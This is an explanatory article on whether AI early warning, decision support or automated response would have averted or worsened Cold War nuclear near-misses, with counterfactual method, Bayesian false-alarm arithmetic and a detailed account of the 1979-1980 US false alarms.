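# Replaying Cold War nuclear near-misses with AI: would it have averted or worsened them?

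## What are the near-misses, and what kinds of AI are imagined in them?

A nuclear near-miss is an incident that could have led to the use of nuclear weapons but did not. Several occurred during the Cold War. Most were false alarms or misreadings of an opponent in a crisis, and popular accounts usually credit one person's judgement with the peaceful ending. How close each came to war is often disputed. As armed forces have adopted artificial intelligence, people who worry about nuclear risk have asked how these incidents would have gone if an AI system had been involved.

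*How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, considers three near-misses: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 and the NATO exercise Able Archer that November. The imagined AI decides whether to launch nuclear weapons and has been trained on the doctrine of its day. The commentary concludes that such a system might have started a nuclear war in all three cases, though a very good AI might have shown restraint, perhaps more than some humans would.

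Pavel Podvig, a researcher who follows Russia's nuclear forces, reconstructed two American false alarms from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). He then asked readers to imagine that the faulty display had been an assessment screen generated by a sophisticated algorithm. He reached no firm answer, but suspected that the technology matters less than the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it.

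On 1 October 2026, at the annual Valdai forum in Russia, Vladimir Putin said that any algorithm would have classified the 1983 alarm as unambiguous grounds for a retaliatory strike, according to *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова* (Mamrov, 2026).

These are three different questions. The Brookings machine decides whether to launch. Podvig's leaves that decision with people and changes only what they look at. Putin's algorithm evaluates the signal, and its evaluation seems to determine the response as well. An answer that holds for one machine may not hold for another, so it helps to know where each would sit in the chain of command.

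### How a warning becomes a decision

In the United States in 1980, the chain began with satellites and radars, which all sent their data to NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado. Its staff assessed the data and passed the assessment to three other command centres: one in the Pentagon, its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers. These three also received data directly from the satellites and radars that watched for missiles launched from submarines. Podvig explains that a duty officer at each of them therefore had two sets of displays, one with direct readings from some of the sensors and the other with NORAD's analysis of all of them.

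If something looked like a threat, the centres held a conference call, which could rise through three levels:

- A Missile Display Conference joined the duty officers at the command centres. About 1,500 to 2,000 events a year led to one in 1979 and 1980, and officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America.
- A Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior people, up to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also set off protective steps, such as the launch of airborne command posts.
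- A Missile Attack Conference brought in the President. Nobody had convened one before 1980, and Podvig thinks that probably nobody has since.

Strategic Air Command had its own procedure, which ran alongside the calls. Its duty controller could send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines without waiting for a conference.

The Soviet chain had similar links, from satellites and radars through a warning centre to the military command and the political leadership. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in Putin's story, was near the start of that chain. He reported on what the satellites had registered and did not control any missiles.

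All of this had to happen within a missile's flight time. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes roughly half an hour to fly between the two countries, and a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast can take much less. Detection, checking and telephoning use up part of that time. Brookings estimates that Petrov had perhaps 20 minutes before the supposed missiles struck. The American Pershing II missiles, soon to be deployed in Europe, would have left Moscow far less time. The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted 33 minutes from the first false reading to the end of the bomber alert, about as long as a real attack would have taken to arrive.

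A leader's options after a warning depend on the country's launch policy. Launch on warning means firing missiles on sensor warning alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but a convincing false alarm calls for the same action as a real attack. Launch under attack means firing while an attack is arriving. Podvig describes the Soviet practice as firing only after sensors had detected nuclear explosions, which a false alarm does not produce. A state can also absorb the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives.

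People often confuse the first two policies, and translation adds to the confusion. At Valdai, Putin used the phrase *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, roughly a retaliatory strike that goes out to meet the attack, which English translators have rendered in more than one way.

### The five incidents

In order of date, the best documented cases are these:

- Washington, October 1962. After American intelligence found Soviet missiles in Cuba, almost all of President John F. Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes. Kennedy himself gets the credit for choosing a naval quarantine and quiet bargaining with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.
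- The Atlantic near Cuba, 27 October 1962. American warships were using signalling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, and its captain, out of contact with Moscow, is said to have ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. Popular accounts credit Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, with talking him out of it.
- American command centres, 9 November 1979 and 3 and 6 June 1980. Displays showed large Soviet missile attacks that were not happening, in 1979 because test data had entered the live warning system and in 1980 because of a faulty chip that cost 47 cents. No single person is the hero here; duty officers compared the displays with the sensors, which had detected nothing.
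- A satellite control centre south of Moscow, 26 September 1983. The Soviet warning system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the launch of five American ICBMs. Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the alarm to be false.
- Western Europe, November 1983. During Able Archer 83 NATO rehearsed the steps towards nuclear use, and Soviet forces readied real nuclear weapons in response. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, advised his superiors not to match the Soviet move.

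The people in these near-misses faced different problems. Petrov and the American duty officers had to judge whether an attack was happening at all. Perroots knew that the Soviet preparations were real and had to work out what they meant. Kennedy knew about the missiles and had to choose what to do. B-59 had essentially no warning chain, because the weapon and the men deciding whether to use it were on the same submarine, so a system trained to spot missile launches would have had no data to analyze. Any claim that AI would have helped or hurt in all five cases has to specify more than one kind of AI.

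### Three kinds of machine

For replaying an incident, it is more useful to sort military AI by the work it takes over than by technique. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists several such techniques among the military uses of AI: classification models, analytic and predictive models, and generative AI. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* sets out the official functions of nuclear command: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making, and force direction, which means carrying out the decision. AI could be used in any of them. Three kinds of system matter for the near-misses.

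AI early warning reads sensor data and judges whether an attack is under way. For example, a classifier might take infrared images from a satellite and estimate the probability that a bright spot is a rocket plume and not sunlight on a cloud. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) lists as benefits that a model can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data, which could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. It also describes the risk that the model may report an attack when there is none, using September 1983 as an illustration.

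People may also be unable to question the machine. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) gives an early version of this worry, in which Russia's leaders look at a high-resolution map of incoming American missiles, drawn by a computer whose reasoning nobody understands. They could ask a human officer how he had reached his conclusion and challenge his data, but with a fully computerised system they might just trust the map. Podvig's imagined screen raises the same problem lower in the chain of command, because a call to NORAD settles little if NORAD's own staff cannot explain how the display was produced.

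AI decision support assesses a situation or recommends actions to people who still decide. For example, a language model could read the intelligence reports on Cuba, draft options for the President and mark one as best. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) describes similar experiments by Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who gave five off-the-shelf language models the role of strategic decision-makers in simulated crises. Unlike decision support, these models made the choices themselves.

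Automated response raises alert levels or releases weapons without a fresh human decision. In a mild form, software would sound the bomber crews' alarm whenever the number of incoming missiles on a display passed a threshold. A human controller sounded the alarm in June 1980. The Soviet system Perimeter, or "dead hand", is a partial precedent for the extreme form. It was designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the leadership. Accounts differ on how automatic it was, and several describe a duty crew who controlled the last step. Perimeter is older than modern AI, and automating a launch does not require much machine intelligence.

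### What governments have promised

Official statements deal almost entirely with the last of these. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) recounts that in November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings, five years of unofficial talks between its experts and Tsinghua University in Beijing had laid the groundwork. The agreement was a change for China, which had not joined a similar pledge two months earlier. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted that non-binding pledge to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions concerning nuclear weapons employment. Wider rules have had less support. *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, from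 Geopolitechs, describes a later summit where only 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration on military AI, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

The Trump administration has kept to the principle in general terms. A senior official told Hirsh in 2025 that it supports "the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety and to call the technology "super intelligence".

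Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and accounts of what they agreed differ slightly. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The same day, Xi, Trump and Putin issued a joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing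 nuclear risks. It does not mention AI. No public statement from that day addressed both AI in military decisions and nuclear war.

Opinions differ on whether the promises would hold. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has distracted researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses less confidence that every nuclear power would keep its promise, citing the Soviet precedent and the appeal automation might have for a weaker state that is losing ground. Both could be right, since a leader who would never hand over the launch decision in peacetime might reconsider if a first strike seemed likely to destroy the chain of command.

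The other two kinds of AI are much closer to real plans. Experts who spoke to Hirsh believe that Russia and China already use AI in their command-and-control systems and that the United States will have to follow. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command. A country could use a classifier to interpret data from its warning satellites, or a language model to advise its president, and still keep its promise that a human decides whether to launch.

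## How can a past incident be replayed fairly with a machine that did not exist?

Any statement about what AI would have done in 1962 or 1983 is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Many historians distrust such claims, and E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games". *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) explains that historians are wary because the writer chooses the turning point, imagines what follows from it and often arrives at the conclusion they wanted. Someone who fears military AI can imagine that a machine in Petrov's place would have been quick to treat the alarm as an attack, while someone who sells it can imagine that the machine would have immediately recognised the sunlight that caused the false alarm.

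Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, argues that good counterfactuals rest on evidence much as ordinary history does. In one of his examples, the CIA arranged for a team of counterintelligence experts to study how it might have caught Aldrich Ames, an officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, before his eventual arrest. The experts imagined safeguards and asked which would have exposed him. They could be fairly precise because they knew a great deal about Ames and his Soviet handlers. Replaying a near-miss is similar, because researchers add an AI system to a well-documented event and ask what would have changed.

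### Standards for a good counterfactual

A counterfactual consists of a change to the past, a supposed result, and the reasoning that connects them. Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed rules for judging all three in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, and most later writers have started from their list.

A fair replay first needs a clear counterfactual, and "if there had been AI" is much vaguer than "if Franz Ferdinand had survived," which is already ambiguous. Levy points out that the archduke's survival could mean that the assassin missed, that he hit the archduke's wife instead, or that nobody tried to kill the archduke. Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently in each case.

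The change should also be as small as possible, an idea that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Lebow's model case is again Sarajevo, where the archduke's car stopped in front of the assassin because the procession had taken a wrong turn. Very little has to change for the archduke to live. A working AI in 1983 is a far bigger change, and probably no replay can strictly satisfy this rule.

The assumptions must also be consistent with each other. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because inventors would have developed the motor car sooner. Jon Elster objected that people with the technology to build cars would almost certainly have built railways as well. The same objection applies to a replay that gives the Soviet Union of 1983 a modern image classifier but leaves it with the satellites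 and computers it actually had.

Finally, the story should agree with the known facts and with established theory, and its reasoning should have implications that people can test on real cases. The theory requirement is the most disputed. Lebow says international relations has no generally accepted theories, and Levy accepts limited generalisations backed by whatever evidence exists. For AI, these requirements are harder to meet at some points in the chain of command than at others. Engineers can measure how often a classifier mistakes clouds for rocket plumes, and psychologists can test how often people accept a machine's wrong answer. Nobody has a comparable way to find out what Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, would have done if a machine had reported five incoming missiles with high confidence.

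The replay should be short because a long story quickly becomes improbable. Lebow shows that five steps with a 50% chance each have a combined probability of about 3%. A route from a machine's false alarm to a nuclear war might also have five steps: the duty officer passes the alarm on, the warning centre confirms it, the high command accepts it, the leader orders a launch and the crews obey. The 3% assumes that each person has an even chance of stopping the process. If they all trust the same screen, the probability could be much higher. Either way, a claim about what the duty officer would have done is safer than a claim about whether there would have been a war.

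### A procedure for the replays

Applied to the near-misses, these standards mean settling five things before asking how the incident would have ended.

1. When the machine arrives. It should be as late as possible. Lebow considers the claim that Richard Nixon, had he won the 1960 election, would have ordered an air strike on the missiles in Cuba. But a President Nixon would probably also have sent American forces to support the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If that had overthrown Fidel Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to. An AI that had been in service for years could have changed earlier events in the same way. The drawback of a late arrival is that nobody on duty has worked with the machine, so the replay must also specify what they know about its record.

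2. What data it receives. It should have only what had reached that post by that minute, and nothing that investigators found out later. In June 1980 it matters a great deal whether the machine has the messages from NORAD's computers, the direct sensor readings, or both. It also needs a rule for missing data. According to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, NORAD worried so much about sabotage that in a nuclear crisis it would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

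3. What it learned from. Its training data should end before the incident. A language model that has read histories of the Cuban missile crisis knows how the crisis ended. An attack classifier has the opposite problem, since no one had ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, and its builders would have had to make do with test launches and simulations.

4. What it may do. This settles whether the replay concerns early warning, decision support or an automated response.

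5. Who hears it, and how long they have. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, American leaders who are prepared to launch on warning have roughly 15 to 25 minutes to decide about an apparent ICBM attack. For missiles from a submarine they have five and a half minutes at most. An AI that saves three minutes is a convenience in one case and could double the time available in the other.

An analyst can then conclude that AI would have averted or shortened the incident, made no difference, or worsened it. Since none of the near-misses led to nuclear war, "averted" refers to the false alarm or the crisis itself. "Worsened" covers a longer alarm, a higher alert level or less time to think, as well as war. "No difference" is also a finding. For example, Levy cites Frank Harvey's study of the Iraq War, which concluded that Al Gore would probably have invaded too if he had become president.

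Each verdict needs to state the condition it depends on. For example, the claim that AI would have made 1983 worse if it had sent its assessment straight to the General Staff, without an officer in between, can be tested against the Soviet chain of command. Without that condition, the claim is hard to dispute or check.

The replay should also continue a little past the end of the incident, because later events can cancel any difference the AI made. McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, made this point about a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965, which people often credit with drawing the United States deeper into Vietnam. "Pleikus are like streetcars", he said, meaning that another would soon have come along. Similarly, an AI that dismissed the false attack warning of 3 June 1980 would not have repaired the chip that caused it, and the same fault produced another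 alarm three days later.

The wording of the question also matters. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when all more violent endings had become impossible. Logically the two answers should match, but the experts thought the outcome had been much less certain when they considered the violent alternatives. Listing the ways an AI could have failed may have the same effect on readers, so it helps to ask, for each incident, both what could have gone wrong and what would still have stopped it.

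### The arithmetic of a warning

For the false alarms, part of the replay is a calculation. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* starts from the fact that sensors can fail in two ways, by missing a real signal or by raising a false alert. What an alarm means depends on how often each happens and on how likely an attack was beforehand, which is known as the base rate or prior. Bayes' theorem combines them:

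posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack, as estimated before the alarm. The posterior odds are the same ratio estimated after the alarm. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an alarm if there is an attack, divided by the probability of an alarm if there is no attack.

Suppose, using invented numbers, a detector flags 99% of attacks and 0.1% of quiet nights. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. If the chance of an attack on any night is 1 in 100,000, the odds of an attack after an alarm are about 990 to 100,000, or a probability of about 1%. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability after the same alarm is about 50%.

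If an attack came on 1 night in 100,000, ten million nights would include 100 attacks. The detector would flag 99 of them, along with about 10,000 quiet nights. So only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, even though the detector is right 99.9% of the time.

The invented error rate, a false alarm on 0.1% of nights, is not absurd. It amounts to one false alarm every two or three years, and Barrett and colleagues report that the United States held either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences each year between 1977 and 1983. The prior is much harder to estimate because there has never been a nuclear missile attack. A chance of 1 in 100,000 per night amounts to one attack in about 270 years, and 1 in 1,000 to one in less than three years. The higher figure would be far too pessimistic for an ordinary night, but perhaps not for the worst night of a crisis.

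A better classifier would help mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would leave the probability that an alarm on a calm night is real at about 1%. To raise that probability to 50%, engineers would have to make false alarms a hundred times rarer. Changing the assumed prior probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 has the same effect with the same machine, so a dispute about whether AI would have helped in 1983 may be a dispute about how likely an attack was that autumn.

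*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) makes the hopeful case that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. With a given detector, though, reducing one usually increases the other. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, examines a 2011 American instruction under which this balance can be adjusted but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Commanders in a regional war, who may have only minutes before a short-range missile lands, accept more false reports to get warnings sooner. Warning of a nuclear attack on the United States has to meet a stricter standard.

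Countries might balance missed attacks against false alarms differently. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. Unlike in American military analysis, the main worry in those writings was false negatives, which in early warning are missed attacks. If designers with that priority tuned the detector to catch 99.9% of attacks and accepted false alarms on 1% of nights, the probability that an alarm on a calm night meant a real attack would be only about 0.1%.

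### Why a second sensor helps, and when it does not

The usual remedy is to check one sensor against another. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes the American practice of using two independent sources that work on different physical principles. In the example, suppose a second detector is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently. The table shows the probability of an attack after the second detector's reading.

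| Illustrative chance of attack beforehand | After one alarm | Independent detector also alarms | Second alarm comes from the same fault | Independent detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1% | about 91% | about 1% | about 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 50% | about 99.9% | about 50% | about 1% |

A lack of sensor detections is valuable evidence against an attack, and the American duty officers relied on it in 1979 and 1980. It counts only if the sensor should have detected missiles by then. A ground radar cannot confirm or rule out a launch while the missiles would still be below its horizon.

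Two sensors are "independent" here if their mistakes are unrelated when there is no attack. Their alarms will still be related overall, because good sensors both respond to a real attack. *Data Reliability*, a set of University of Illinois lecture notes, has an example in which John and Sally both follow Mike on Twitter and sometimes repeat his posts. Someone who sees them both repeat the same claim has heard it only from Mike.

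Even a modest overlap in the causes of the detectors' false alarms makes two alarms much weaker evidence of an attack. If one in ten of the first detector's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, such as a bad chip in a shared computer, then the probability of attack after two alarms on a calm night is about 9%, rather than the 91% it would be with no overlap.

An AI that works from the same satellite image or corrupted message as everyone else may repeat their error with more confidence, so adding one to a warning system does not necessarily add a second opinion. Several AI models may also fail to catch one another's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got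 a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. These were language models answering written questions, and missile classifiers might share fewer errors, but anyone who proposes a panel of AIs for 1983 would need evidence that their errors are independent.

### Where the base rate comes from

An AI system may contain a base rate that nobody chose. Engineers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because real positives are rare. If they did that here and did not correct for it, the machine would in effect start from a 50% chance of attack. After the alarm in the example, it would display a 99.9% probability of attack, when the right answer for a calm night is 1%. An officer who could not know this might reasonably be terrified.

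People set base rates too, and in a crisis they raise them. Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence, the general assessment of whether an attack is likely, to a Bayesian prior. They quote Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Political tension could therefore count for as much as a second sensor. In the example, that would raise the probability of attack from 1% to 91%, even though only one sensor had raised an alarm.

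How likely an attack must be to justify a warning depends on what people would do in response. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, study an analyst who can alert a superior now or wait for more information. A 1% chance of attack might justify sending bomber crews to their aircraft, which is fairly easy to do and to reverse, but it would not justify launching missiles. An AI that reported the 1% correctly could still do harm if its software did not distinguish between these two responses.

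The analyst can therefore make almost any machine look safe or dangerous by choosing a suitable prior. The best protection is to state the prior and try others. Barrett and colleagues did something similar. They had no historical cases from which to estimate the probability that a leader would launch on a mistaken warning during a crisis, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

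## Would AI have stopped the American false warnings of 1979 and 1980 sooner?

On 9 November 1979 and on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, American command centres displayed Soviet missile attacks that no satellite or radar had detected. The errors arose in the computers that turned sensor data into displays and messages. An AI reading the sensors would have found no attack from the start. But NORAD also knew on 3 June that there was no attack, and the alarm still lasted more than half an hour. Whether AI would have ended it sooner depends on why people who knew the alarm was false took so long to stand down.

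### November 1979: a test on the live system

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack that NORAD was using to test its computers somehow reached the live warning displays, and the system automatically sent it on to the other command centres. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described what followed in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and the Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them had detected none, and the satellites, which were also working normally, had registered no launches. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed such discrepancies within 60 seconds,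 and everyone involved had dismissed the attack in under six minutes.

Other accounts differ. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the length of NORAD's assessment at eight minutes. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, confirms that ten fighters took off and that the President's airborne command post took off without him.

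Wright also repeats the popular story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, since the false attack data came from test software. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that he did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the incident it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress.

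### May and June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

On 28 May 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At about the same time, one at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, and NORAD began looking for the cause. Six days later the false missiles came back and stayed longer. Podvig pieced together the minutes from conflicting documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*:

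| Eastern time, 3 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200. |
| 02:27 | Its duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports "all clear", since no sensor has detected anything. |
| 02:29 | The display has cleared. Crews shut down the engines but stay on board. |
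| 02:31 | The same display shows 2,020 ICBMs. |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference. Soon afterwards the display shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly already landed. |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. |
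| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 02:54 | NORAD issues a formal "no". |
| 02:57 | The conference ends. Strategic Air Command ends its own alert a minute later. |

The escalation at 02:49 is the strangest step. US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the alarms for the Armed Services Committee, report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that every command post already believed the data were wrong. They say the duty officer called the higher conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig thinks this explanation is far too generous. Pacific Command's aircraft took off because of the higher conference and stayed in the air for several hours.

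Hart and Goldwater also explain the fault. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the device that assembled them changed some of the zeros to twos at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), never showed a false missile. Its staff could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

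Some details do not fit the faulty-chip explanation. Podvig points out that a chip that writes twos does not explain 9,000 missiles. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

The fault recurred on 6 June, when NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. Engineers had installed software to catch a repeat, but it did not work. Strategic Air Command saw 2,000 ICBMs on its display and again sent its crews to start their engines. GAO lists a Threat Assessment Conference for that day, apparently by mistake. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, puts the response below that level.

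The most famous story about these alarms also has an uncertain date. In the memoirs of Robert Gates, later the US Secretary of Defense, William Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls again to report 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute away from calling the President when Odom calls a third time to say other warning systems have detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The numbers look more like the 200 and 2,020 missiles of the June alarm. If June is right, the report of an all-out attack reached Brzezinski at least three minutes after NORAD had declared all clear. In that case, a faster machine at NORAD would not have helped him, because the delay was in passing on the all-clear.

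### When the sensor itself is wrong

Other false alarms began with a sensor that had detected something real. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland detected the moon rising and reported it as a massive Soviet attack, with a certainty of 99.9% according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015).

A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, and according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, it appeared on the screens exactly as an echo from a much nearer missile might have. Brainerd Holmes, an engineer on the project, worked out the cause from a description over the telephone. Engineers had a reliable fix within weeks, though accounts disagree about how calm everyone other than Holmes was at the time.

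The radar's designers had tried to prevent false alarms. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject echoes from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official account of the radar network, but nobody had thought of the moon. The station had begun initial operation only four days before the alarm, and it did not yet have the tracking radar that later helped reduce false alarms.

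On 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described to Brzezinski how chilling it was to hear this on the telephone and wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

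The missiles in the March 1980 incident were real. Soviet forces launched four from submarines near the Kuril Islands as part of their training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the possible paths of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

In all these cases, how useful AI would be depends on where the error enters the chain. If it enters after the sensors, as in June 1980, clean data still exist and a machine that receives them can expose the mistake. If the sensor has misread a real object, its raw data help only if the machine knows what else could have produced them or can check another sensor. An alarm's place in the detection sequence can also be evidence. In June 1978 a computer error produced a warning from a radar that was one of the last in the sequence. Odom (1978) noted in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had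 therefore seemed very unlikely from the beginning, presumably because the earlier sensors should have detected it first.

Most alarms came from sensors, and officers dealt with them every day. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine Missile Display Conferences in 1979, plus 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine ones and 69 for possible threats. The usual figure of 1,500 to 2,000 a year fits 1979 but is much too low for 1980. The 18-month total was 3,850 conferences, or about seven a day. Only four led to a Threat Assessment Conference, and two of those came from faults inside the computer system.

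### Replaying the alarms with AI early warning

If NORAD had installed an AI classifier in the spring of 1980 and trained it on everything recorded up to then, the classifier would have had thousands of examples of harmless events that looked a little like missile launches. Such a system needs these examples to learn the difference. It might well have made many of the daily conferences unnecessary.

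The AI would have learned almost nothing from the routine conferences about faults like the one in June 1980, because all 3,703 began with a real signal at a sensor or a change to the sensors themselves. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment also sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this before June 1980.

This classifier would have made no difference at NORAD on 3 June. The sensors had detected no missiles, so it would have reported no attack, which NORAD's staff were already telling the other command posts. At Strategic Air Command, it could have compared the direct sensor readings there with NORAD's message and flagged the mismatch within seconds. Podvig thinks Strategic Air Command had no direct readings to check for the reported 2,020 ICBMs. But Hart and Goldwater's description suggests that the satellites, at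 least, should have detected those launches too, had they been real.

The duty controller would then have known that the warning was probably false before he sounded the alarm. He might have sounded it anyway, because his instructions were to alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack. Brown (1980) explained the reasoning to Carter in *False Missile Alerts*. Some nuclear bombers had always been in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 they waited on the ground, so crews had to get ready after any warning, however unlikely it might later turn out to be. According to the Pentagon, duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning, and Strategic Air Command took these steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous. More certainty that the warning was false would not have changed the response unless the rule had also changed.

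The Air Force did change the rule. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper from July 1980, Strategic Air Command would in future wait for NORAD to express confidence in a warning or for direct sensor data to arrive. Waiting is risky because a missile from a nearby submarine leaves the bombers only minutes to escape. The new rule also does not require AI, because a person or a very simple program can compare two displays.

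AI could have helped more with the sensor errors. NORAD kept a catalogue of artificial objects in orbit and predicted when they would fall, but GAO found that NORAD's computers were too weak to use its best tracking methods on most of the more than 4,000 objects. A better system might have matched the radar track of October 1979 to a falling rocket before anyone had to make a phone call.

The Thule case is less encouraging. A classifier trained on meteors and the northern lights could have misclassified the moon as missiles, as the original system did. A modern language model with an almanac might have identified the moon as a possible cause, as Holmes did, but only if someone had asked it what else could be causing the echoes.

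### An adviser that reads the displays

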